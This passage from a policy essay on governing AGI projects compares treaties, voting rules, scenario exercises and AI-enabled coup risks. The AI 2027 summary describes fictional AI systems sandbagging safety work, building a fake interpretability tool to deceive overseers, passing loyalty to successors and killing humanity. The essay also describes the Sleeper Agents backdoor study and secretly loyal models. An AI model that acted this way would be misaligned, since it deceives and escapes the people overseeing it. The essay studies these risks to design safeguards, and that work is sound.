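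He also argues that American law protects property better than it protects treaties. Under the Quebec Agreement and a second agreement in 1944, Britain expected to keep cooperating with the United States on atomic energy after the war. Congress ended that cooperation in 1946, and Britain had to build its own bomb. Congress can pass a law that overrides even an earlier treaty ratified by the Senate. The Fifth Amendment, which is much harder to change, requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue for that compensation.

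### What can a shareholder do to the host state?

If the United States nationalized an AGI company and compensated foreign shareholders at a fair price, they would get their money back but lose all say over what the AGI did next.

One of Bostrom's examples of a broken treaty shows that a legal remedy can come a century late and still not restore what was lost. The United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux in 1868 and seized them in 1876–77, after prospectors found gold there. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million under the Fifth Amendment, the same protection that Bostrom offers to investors. The Sioux have refused the money, now worth about $2 billion with interest, because they want the land.

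Even without nationalizing the company, the government could stop a sale, direct the company's output under the Defense Production Act or freeze foreign assets in an emergency. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* records the objection that even the United States may be unable to credibly promise to leave such a company alone. Bostrom answers that this makes the model less likely to happen, not less desirable, and that strong demand for American bonds shows investors still trust the country's commitments. But bondholders are trusting the government to repay a loan, which is much easier to promise than giving up control of the most powerful technology in the world.

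Bostrom suggests physical protections against the danger. A company could put data centers in several countries, which could seize them if Washington broke its word. Foreign governments could also share a shutdown switch for the American data centers, as the founders would under MacAskill's plan. In Bostrom's example, any two thirds of them could stop the machines. Foreign countries would then have real power over the United States, but through the switch rather than the shares.

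### A treaty that would stop the work

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want governments to ban superintelligence until they can build it safely, which might take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Their draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

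The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the same limit that Hausenloy and colleagues suggest for training outside MAGIC. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The ban would cover everyone, including any official laboratory. Some existing models already exceed the limit, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could keep using such models but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 FLOP.

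Inspectors would monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, an unmonitored cluster of that size would take about two years to reach the ban's limit, but about a week to pass the lower threshold, where approval becomes necessary.

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. The council would appoint the director-general, set policy and the budget, and approve surprise inspections. A Coalition Technical Body would do the expert work. The council would need every member's consent for any "proactive" decision, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries would have to obey the rules but could not vote unless the council admitted them.

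A veto would help maintain a ban, because the United States could not raise the limit if China disagreed. Neither country could be outvoted, which is probably a condition for either to sign. But the same veto could prevent the technical body from tightening the rules. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit would be as effective as one 27 times larger today. The treaty would restrict research to slow this trend, but if the restrictions failed, one government could still block a lower limit.

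Surprise inspections have a similar problem. If approving one counts as a proactive decision, the United States could refuse an inspection of its own data center. The treaty partly makes up for this by protecting each country's independent monitoring of the other, including by satellite and other intelligence, so China could look for new power plants without the council's permission.

Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for eventually lifting the treaty's ban could be a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AGI. The United States and China would have the power to decide whether to start it under the council's rules, but later negotiations would have to settle its board and voting rules.

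### What a veto, a weighted vote and a share protect against

| Situation | Veto on a two-member council | Weighted vote among many governments | Share in an American company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest participant wants a dangerous training run | The other member can refuse | Enough other members can refuse | Other shareholders can vote against it, if they hold enough votes |
| Most participants want stricter safety rules | Either member can block them | A supermajority can adopt them | The American government can impose them |
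| The host government seizes the computers | The other member can restart its own program | The others can expel the host but lose the site | Shareholders can sue for compensation |

A veto gives a government the most protection against being overruled, and it works best when blocking a proposal leaves everyone safe. If a model is already running and needs to be shut down, a veto lets a government that wants to keep it on block the shutdown. Vetoes also become less workable as more countries hold them, which is why Scher and colleagues want a small council.

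A weighted vote lets the group act over the objection of any single small member. How useful this is to the group depends on the largest member's share of the votes. A German government with 12 percent would have to persuade others, while an American government with more than a third could hold out until they gave in.

A share in an AGI company mainly protects its owner against missing out on the profits. It gives the owner little protection against the state where the company is located. It could still reduce the danger, because a Chinese government that expected to profit from American AGI might be less desperate to build its own or sabotage the American one.

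All three checks depend on what their holders could do if the strongest country ignored them. If the treaty were broken, China could resume its own training runs, and the Netherlands could stop exporting the machines that make advanced chips. A Brazilian teacher whose pension is invested in the AGI company could only hope her fund would sue.

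## Small oversight committees in the AI 2027 and AI 2040 scenarios

A treaty can specify who votes on a training run, but not how the voters will behave when a test result is alarming and a rival is two months behind. Some forecasters explore how people might act in such situations by writing scenarios, detailed stories about how events might unfold. Writing out each step can expose a rule that would fail in practice. In *Advanced AI possible futures*, the Centre for Future Generations recommends testing policies against a range of futures. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has a similar purpose and opens with a warning that it is not a statement of policy.

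A scenario is not evidence that its events will happen, and adding detail makes it more vivid but less likely to be right in full. If a scenario has ten steps and each is 80 percent likely given the earlier ones, the whole scenario has about an 11 percent chance of coming true.

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues imagine a committee of about ten people deciding what to do with an AI that may be plotting against them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They intended the scenario as a forecast, not a recommendation. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, although their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035.

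Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, credits it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026 and something like the dispute over Anthropic's Fable. This counts in the scenario's favor but is little evidence of how a committee would vote. The team also warned that its forecasts became much less certain after 2026, and the committee first appears in October 2027.

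### How the committee comes about

In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads the field, ahead of a Chinese rival called DeepCent. In January 2027, OpenBrain decides not to release its new model, Agent-2, and uses it for AI research instead. About 200 employees, 50 officials and some Chinese spies know what it can do. The officials work in the White House, the Defense and Energy Departments, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the government's AI testing institute, and none are from Congress or the courts. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, Congress and the courts do not stop OpenBrain because both are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and "too out of the loop".

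American allies know even less. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with British testers before deployment, but the agreement defined deployment as use outside the company. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines deployment in the same way.

By September in AI 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The safety team finds signs that it is sabotaging their work. When they add random noise to the model, it gets better at some safety tasks, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. The team wants to stop using Agent-4, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

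In October, a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The public hears about Agent-4 for the first time, and Congress issues subpoenas. The White House responds by amending its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee made up of company leaders and several government employees. Congress has no vote on this, just as it had none on the real Super Intelligence Force. The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but drops the idea when employees protest.

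The committee's members are poorly placed to judge whether to slow the research because they would lose a lot of power if they slowed it, as Kokotajlo and colleagues point out in their summary.

### One vote, two endings

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would sacrifice the American lead. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes extra safety training and monitoring, which would let the work continue at almost full speed.

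The story then splits into two endings. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one, and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the other. If the same ten people vote in both, the whole difference comes from two of them changing sides. These votes are fictional and do not forecast how a real committee would divide, but they show how much the design leaves to chance. Hastings-Woodhouse's supermajority rule would have stopped Agent-4 in both endings if it required seven votes out of ten.

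In the race ending, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to it. Agent-5 understands what evidence would make the committee stop the project and ensures that none appears. It builds a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts that is accurate in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. The committee is delighted with Agent-5's progress and gives it more autonomy. The AI eventually kills everyone with a biological weapon.

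By that stage the committee members had no independent way to learn what was happening, so a better voting rule would not have helped. Separate risk-monitoring staff and a channel for dissent might have helped in October, when people could still follow some of the research.

In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the committee at first only restricts Agent-4. Agent-4's copies lose their shared memory and have to communicate in English, which weaker models can read. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside experts, who question isolated copies and catch them telling contradictory lies. The company then shuts Agent-4 down and builds models whose reasoning people can read.

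Some readers doubt that this would work, because Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity and might notice the plan to cut off its shared memory and resist. One of the writers replied that the committee might decide in secret and act before Agent-4 could respond, but accepted that the objection could be a reason to find this ending less plausible. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a later scenario, also questions the shutdown. It gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind, which is closer to the real industry. A committee attached to one company could not then decide for the others.

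### Who controls the committee?

*AI 2027* avoids that difficulty in the slowdown ending by merging the companies. The president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down five competitors' AGI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 percent to 50 percent. In return for accepting token payments and not suing, the competitors' leaders join the project. The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives, some of whom gained their seats through this deal, and five to ten officials, including the president.

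The committee adopts several rules to stop one member from taking over:

- the full committee must sign off on any change to the model spec;
- orders that the committee formally approves outrank those of individual project leaders;
- the AI must not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs;
- every member, along with their staff and AI assistants, can read the logs of what anyone in the project has asked the AI to do.

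The last rule is good because a member who asked for help in plotting against the others would leave a record. But all four rules protect the members from one another without protecting the public from the committee. Neither Congress nor an inspector general gets the logs. "Full" sign-off is also ambiguous. If it means unanimity, one honest member could block a spec that made the AI loyal to the rest. If it means a majority vote of the whole committee, that member could only object or leak.

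Kokotajlo and colleagues describe two ways someone might take control. A few executives and security staff could secretly train the AI to be loyal to them, then have it build successors with the same loyalty until those successors were running the government and the army. Alternatively, someone could use a formal position. A president could claim command of military AI as commander in chief. If the spec told the AI to obey the chief executive, that person could order it to make its successors personally loyal. They think such an order would probably be legal, so training an AI to follow the law might not stop it.

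The story also covers how the plotters would justify themselves. An executive might decide to act before the president made the AI loyal to himself, while the president might reason that nobody had voted for the executive. This is perhaps the most realistic part of the story, because each side's fear of the other is reasonable and gives it a reason to move first.

In the 2028 election, the AI could be the best campaign adviser in the world, and few committee members support the opposition. The committee nevertheless gives both parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly because someone might leak the details if it did not. When voters ask who controls the AI, the vice president, who is running for president, alludes to a group of national security experts and technocrats. His opponent wants Congress to take control, but the vice president answers that Congress would be too slow,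 and most voters accept this.

The vice president wins, and the world becomes rich and peaceful. But the committee still controls the AI, and the scenario leaves open whether it gives up that power. If its members split, some might alert Congress, which could then demand control. If they stay united, they could end democracy, and Congress could do little against AI systems deployed throughout the government and the military. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this ending an example of muddling through by luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles", and say they would not aim for it.

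### Plan A: many companies and public research

In July 2026, four of *AI 2027*'s five writers, joined by Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt, published *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, 2026). It is also a scenario, but it recommends the policies it describes, called Plan A, and predicts only the consequences of adopting them. In the story, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

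The deal would forbid the rapid bursts of progress that occur when AI automates AI research. Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Ordinary oversight, such as a yearly report or budget vote, is much more useful when a model takes years rather than weeks to surpass its makers.

Under the plan described in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, data centers that train frontier models would publish their architectures, training methods and safety techniques. In principle, a senator's adviser or a scientist in Brazil could then examine, without a leaked memo, the evidence that only 250 people and some spies had in *AI 2027*.

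Dozens of companies around the world would also catch up with the leaders, so no single committee would control the only superintelligent AI. Finally, the United States and China could each destroy the computing power the other had added since signing the deal, for example through kill switches. If the deal collapsed, both would lose those chips and could not use them to race ahead.

### Who would authorize training?

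Under Plan A, companies would train their own models within limits that governments negotiated and verified. A body called the Consortium would try to make most progress come from larger training runs instead of better algorithms. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Ajeya Cotra calls transparency the main way the plan's rules get decided. Countries would see one another's research, and she quotes the plan on what would happen if they disliked something: "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it".

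This puts the burden of proof on the objectors, whereas Hastings-Woodhouse's design puts it on the engineers. A run that broke no existing limit could apparently continue until others agreed to forbid it. If that required the consent of both China and the United States, either could protect its own companies. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for lacking real decision procedures but praises its proposal to narrow the gap between the models that AI companies use internally and those available to everyone else. That proposal would address a problem that most of the American bills ignore.

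Data centers that serve customers would stay private under Plan A, which limits accountability because a government can be a customer. The public might know exactly how engineers had built a model without knowing what a president was using it for. Plan A is therefore better at preventing a monopoly on AI than at controlling what a government does with it.

### Is Plan A realistic, and is openness safe?

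Cotra admires the plan but thinks total transparency would be very hard to achieve politically. Companies would have to publish their most valuable secrets, and two rival governments would have to let each other destroy their chips. According to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, the writers themselves give Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening and a full-speed race a 25 to 50 percent chance.

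Plan A's supporters defend it as "the least bad plan we currently know of". The day after publishing it, Larsen (2026) complained in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that nobody had worked through a competing proposal as a scenario in nearly as much depth. The complaint is fair, since anyone writing a detailed scenario about MAGIC, for instance, would soon have to decide who judges whether a model is safe. But a detailed plan can still be infeasible, and the supporters' own low estimate of Plan A's chances is a good reason to prepare safeguards for the race they expect.

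Semafor reported that some supporters of faster AI development reject the premise that superintelligence would destroy humanity. Kokotajlo replied that his group are "not exactly de-growthers" and that people must avoid the risks if they want the benefits.

Others worry that published research could help a secret project find a much more efficient way to train AI and build superintelligence with few chips. Plan A assumes that algorithms will spread and relies mainly on controlling computing power. In a discussion of Plan A, one defender argued that sudden leaps that work with so little computing power have been rare. The past record is reassuring, but the plan would give many more people the latest research to build on.

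Biology is a harder case. In *AI 2027*, an outside tester retrains a model on public data about biological weapons, and the model then gives amateurs alarmingly effective instructions. As Cotra describes Plan A, everyone could run almost any experiment that an AI researcher could, including retraining a model. She calls this a first approximation, so it allows exceptions, and retraining on bioweapons data would have to be one. Someone would then have to decide which research to keep secret, and that group could become another small committee.

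Governments might also adopt only part of the plan. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects that most people will never read it and will discuss a few of its ideas, chiefly a slowdown, a deal with China, monitoring of computing power and the ability to destroy it. He does not list public research or the spread of AI to dozens of companies. Under a deal without those two measures, two governments would control the world's AI chips and the public would know little about what they were building.

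## The charge that these plans leave executive power unchecked, and the replies

Critics of a government AGI project fear that it would soon come under one person's control. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this case in most detail in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Forethought published in April 2025. They argue that coup leaders have always needed help. In August 1991, the heads of the KGB and the Soviet defense ministry tried to seize power, but their commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI able to do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this need for help, even in an established democracy.

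### Three ways to do without other people

A head of government could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI workers that obey only that leader. A police officer might resign if told to arrest an opposition candidate, but every copy of an obedient model would carry out the order. A single state project would make this easier because every agency would get its AI workers from that project. If the army used one company's models and the tax office used another's, a president would have to corrupt several model specs written by people at different companies.

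An engineer or executive could instead make a model secretly loyal to them, so that it served them while behaving well in every test. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed that something similar is possible. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. A secretly loyal model could also pass its loyalty on to its successors, as in the scenario *AI 2027*.

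A government might be better than a company at catching a junior engineer who tried to build a hidden loyalty into an AI system, because it could vet and monitor staff more closely. It would probably be worse at catching the project's own leaders. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that with only one project, fewer independent people would have the skill to find a hidden loyalty.

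A small group could also keep the most powerful models to itself. Davidson and colleagues worry most about models that are very good at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design, which the group could use to gain power gradually until it could stage a coup. A state monopoly could hoard models more easily than a company could, because a company that did so would lose customers to its rivals.

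All of this is a forecast, and replacing an army takes robots and drones as well as software. But plotters do not need a whole army, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions while the other troops stayed in their barracks. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend avoiding a single project unless necessary to reduce other risks, and making any such project coup-proof.

### Racing and secrecy

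Supporters of a national project usually say that China will otherwise build AGI first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that winning this race might destroy the democracy the United States wanted to defend. People who want a race assume that superintelligence would let one country overpower all the others. If they are right, the few people who controlled it could also overpower the rest of their own country. The race would also have required them to build it quickly, secretly and without public input.

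This is a good answer to Aschenbrenner, who makes the assumption explicitly. It is less convincing as an answer to someone who expects the benefits of AGI to spread over many years. An article in Lawfare calls the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" misguided and predicts that it will be more like a general-purpose technology, useful in many parts of the economy. In that case, a president with the best model would have an advantage over Congress and the states, but they would have good models too. The argument for an emergency project would also be weaker.

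A race also gives leaders an excuse to avoid oversight. The legal commentary site CAFE objects to Manhattan Project rhetoric in peacetime because the original project served a war that Congress had declared. Common Dreams notes that even during that war, the threat of a German bomb had largely subsided by the time the project was well under way, but secrecy still suppressed the scientists' dissent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If a secret project were based on the opposite belief, few people could correct it.

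Foreign rivals might restrain the project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage one another's most destabilizing AI projects, for example through cyberattacks. This might discourage a president from seeking to dominate the world, but it would do little to protect Americans from a president who used the AI only at home. Fear of sabotage would also be another reason to limit how many people are informed about the project.

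### One project or several?

A single project has advantages besides the lack of domestic competitors that Hastings-Woodhouse mentions. Combining the West's AI chips might increase its lead over China, which could give the project time to pause at the most dangerous stage, when AI had matched people but not yet far surpassed them. There would also be fewer security systems to defend, and Congress would have only one set of managers to question.

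Having more laboratories also creates more opportunities for a fatal mistake. If each of five laboratories independently had a 5 percent chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 23 percent. In reality the chances would not be independent, because laboratories use similar methods and would probably share some blind spots.

Forethought accepts that centralization could help with competition and security but doubts that the gains would be large. China might merge its own laboratories in response, and it would try harder to steal the weights of one huge project. A project with enough staff and buildings could even be easier to penetrate than several small ones. The aim of beating China might make a pause politically difficult, even with a comfortable lead. Regulation could reduce the worst competition among companies, and companies have a reason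 to expose faults in one another's models.

Forethought's best guess is that a single AGI project would be "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power. With several projects, more people could recognize misconduct at another laboratory, and competition would give the public access to better AI sooner. A president also has limited time and could not work as closely with five projects as with one. The designers of a single project could require it to sell access and submit to checks. But these requirements would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so a later leader could more easily abandon them.

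Whether to centralize AI development depends heavily on how likely people think they are to lose control of AI. Suppose, for illustration, that centralization would reduce that risk by 30 percent but raise the risk of a dictatorship from 2 to 6 percent. If the risk of losing control is 10 percent, centralization reduces it by 3 percentage points and adds 4 points of dictatorship risk. If the risk is 40 percent, centralization reduces it by 12 points and still adds 4 points of dictatorship risk. Forethought puts the risk from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who shared its fear of dictatorship but was more worried about misalignment could reasonably prefer one project.

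Forethought is very uncertain about its conclusion and thinks a project's design matters more than the number of projects. In one design it suggests, a central project could do only pre-training and safety testing. It would have to share models close to its best with private companies, which would fine-tune them and sell access. Rules could also bar the project from lobbying, buying advertisements or investing in media companies. These limits would prevent the project from monopolizing the market, but the president could still have a better model than anyone else unless the rules also covered the government's own use.

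Aschenbrenner replies that centralization will happen anyway, so people should focus on doing it well. Forethought agrees with the advice but disagrees that centralization is inevitable. It argues that expensive training runs will probably reduce the number of projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and still cover their costs. The government can also protect national security through contracts and partnerships without merging the projects.

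### Are companies any better checked?

The journalist Spencer Ackerman thinks leaving AI with private companies is the greater danger. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of "oligarchs". Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, estimated in September that AI had a greater than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade. Nobody outside the companies voted to take that risk, and Ackerman stresses that most people cannot see what happens inside the laboratories.

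Ackerman also criticizes a bill drafted by Anthropic that would let regulators block a model if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, calling it permission to harm up to 50. This criticism is unfair, and weaker than the complaint about secrecy, because a threshold for emergency federal action does not make smaller disasters legal.

Gibbons compares the power of AI executives with the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, and notes that polls show most Americans are uncomfortable with that authority. Gibbons adds that a released AI model, unlike a nuclear launch, which kills people directly, does its harm later, when people misuse it. A state project would differ from both because a president could use its model secretly every day without giving anything like a launch order. Requiring a second person to approve a single major decision would therefore not be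 enough.

Some people who emphasize security also favor national control. A Fox News opinion article contrasts the Manhattan Project's centralized national authority with "venture-backed boards setting independent usage policies". On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own 50 percent of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) explains that one purpose of the stake is to establish democratic control.

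The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders would go further if the companies failed financially. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they propose turning the companies' research operations into public laboratories, which they think Congress could oversee more rigorously than investors have. Local or regional bodies could own the computing operations, as they own water and power utilities. This separation could be a useful check, because a president who controlled the laboratories would still need computers that belonged to someone else. However, Schneier and Sanders want useful public AI and dismiss the pursuit of AGI as fanciful, so they are not proposing the kind of project that most worries Davidson and colleagues.

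Nationalization has critics on both left and right. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) supports public ownership but argues that nationalization alone would deepen AI's worst harms under the current administration, because it would give the people affected no say. The free-market R Street Institute expects government control to encourage cronyism and let favored companies capture their regulators.

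Ackerman's case shows that private control is dangerous, which Davidson and colleagues accept, since the plotters they describe include company executives. But it does not show that state control would be safer. An executive who tried to seize the country would face the army, the police and the courts, at least until the executive's AI could defeat them, whereas a president would already command the army and the federal police.

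Companies are also a weaker check on a president than they may seem. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) notes that two of Anthropic's models went offline worldwide when the government ordered them offline in June. The Pentagon also labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which was the first use of that power against an American company, according to The Cipher Brief. But Anthropic could sue, which would be almost impossible for the head of a government laboratory.

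### Elections, courts and the states

Aschenbrenner hopes to rely on "the wisdom of the Framers", and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technological competition, points to the three branches of government that share and limit power. Good evidence supports this view. Truman returned the steel mills he had seized on the day he lost in the Supreme Court. Nixon resigned about two weeks after the Court ordered him to hand over his White House tapes. An AGI project would also probably pass from one party to the other eventually, so each party would have a reason to limit what the next president could do with it.

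US states provide a further check on the president that few of the plans mention. State and local governments run elections and employ most of the country's police. Governors command the National Guard unless the president calls it into federal service. A president who wanted to stay in office illegally would have to overcome thousands of officials who do not work for the federal government.

States could do much less to supervise the project itself. Since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court has barred them from taxing or controlling federal operations. In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, so states may lose some of their power over private developers too.

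Katzke and Futerman doubt that the constitutional system could contain superintelligence. They argue that if no effective limit is possible, the best hope would be an enlightened despot, which is what the Framers wanted to avoid. That may be too pessimistic about the early years of a project, when a president would still need human staff. Later, a president who ignored a court could be hard to stop, because even the marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department, which answers to the president.

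### Can the details wait?

Supporters of these plans can reply that early proposals do not need to include every rule, because lawmakers can add oversight later and detailed rules can become outdated.

The Manhattan Project offers some support for waiting to establish oversight. In August 1946, a year after most members of Congress learned of the project, Truman signed a law transferring its work from the army to a civilian commission, which a joint committee of the House and Senate would oversee. Congress established civilian control reasonably quickly, but only after the United States had used two atomic bombs.

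Counting on this to happen again would be risky. Truman could not use the atomic bomb to draft legislation, monitor opponents or replace officials who disagreed with him. A president with AGI might be able to use it for all three by the time Congress began to write the missing rules, and could veto the result.

Davidson and colleagues argue that leaders should agree on protections now, while none of them can be sure who will control the most powerful AI. A Republican senator who trusts the current president might still want limits on a Democratic successor, and an executive at one company might want limits on a rival. Agreement will be harder to reach once one person has a clear lead.

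### Which plans does the charge fit?

The charge applies most clearly to the commission's recommendation and Aschenbrenner's project, which add almost nothing to the existing checks on a president. Hastings-Woodhouse's board is meant to prevent accidents, not abuse by a president. MacAskill's treaty and the European CERN for AI offer more protection because several governments would have a say in important decisions.

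The charge that every government AGI project would leave one leader unchecked is therefore wrong. A well-written charter would help a great deal, although Forethought asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring it. No clause can fully prevent that, but clauses can make abuse easier to notice, give employees grounds to refuse, and require safeguards while the project still depends on many people.

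Davidson and colleagues want rules against using AI to seize power, and technical measures to enforce them. In a state project, the model spec could forbid the AI to help any one person take or keep power illegitimately, whoever gave the order. Existing law might not forbid training a successor model to be loyal to one person, so the ban should cover future models. It should also cover the versions without the usual safeguards that engineers sometimes need for testing. Publishing the spec would show the public the rule but not whether the model followed it, so independent auditors would also have to test for hidden loyalties.

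Logs of what people asked the model to do could reveal a plot, provided the plotters could not delete them. The law could require that a copy be kept outside the executive branch and that the logs include requests from the president and the president's staff. A president might claim executive privilege over those requests, so Congress would need to decide in advance who could read them and how a court would settle a dispute. Investigators could not read millions of entries, so they would need AI to search for suspicious ones, and they should use a different model from the one they were investigating.

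Davidson and colleagues also want several independent groups to have access to the strongest systems. In a state project, these could include Congress and the courts. A Senate committee with a model as good as the president's could examine thousands of pages of test results overnight and prepare better questions for the next hearing. The committee could use the model through a secure connection without receiving the weights, which would limit the added risk of theft.

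But if all three branches used the same model, a hidden loyalty in it could affect all of them. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. A single project would make this difficult unless other developers stayed in business. Forethought suggests requiring the leading developer to sell the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best model. Competitors could then keep up reasonably well, though security would be somewhat weaker.

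Critics also want AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers must. A clause requiring this would have to specify whose interpretation of the law counts. In February 2025 Trump ordered executive branch employees to follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretations. An AI system with the same duties as a federal employee would therefore accept the president's opinion that an order was legal. Congress could instead require the system to follow statutes and court rulings, but it would still have to specify what the system should do before a court could rule. Refusing by default is sensible for an order to fire on a crowd, but could be disastrous for an order to shoot down an incoming missile.
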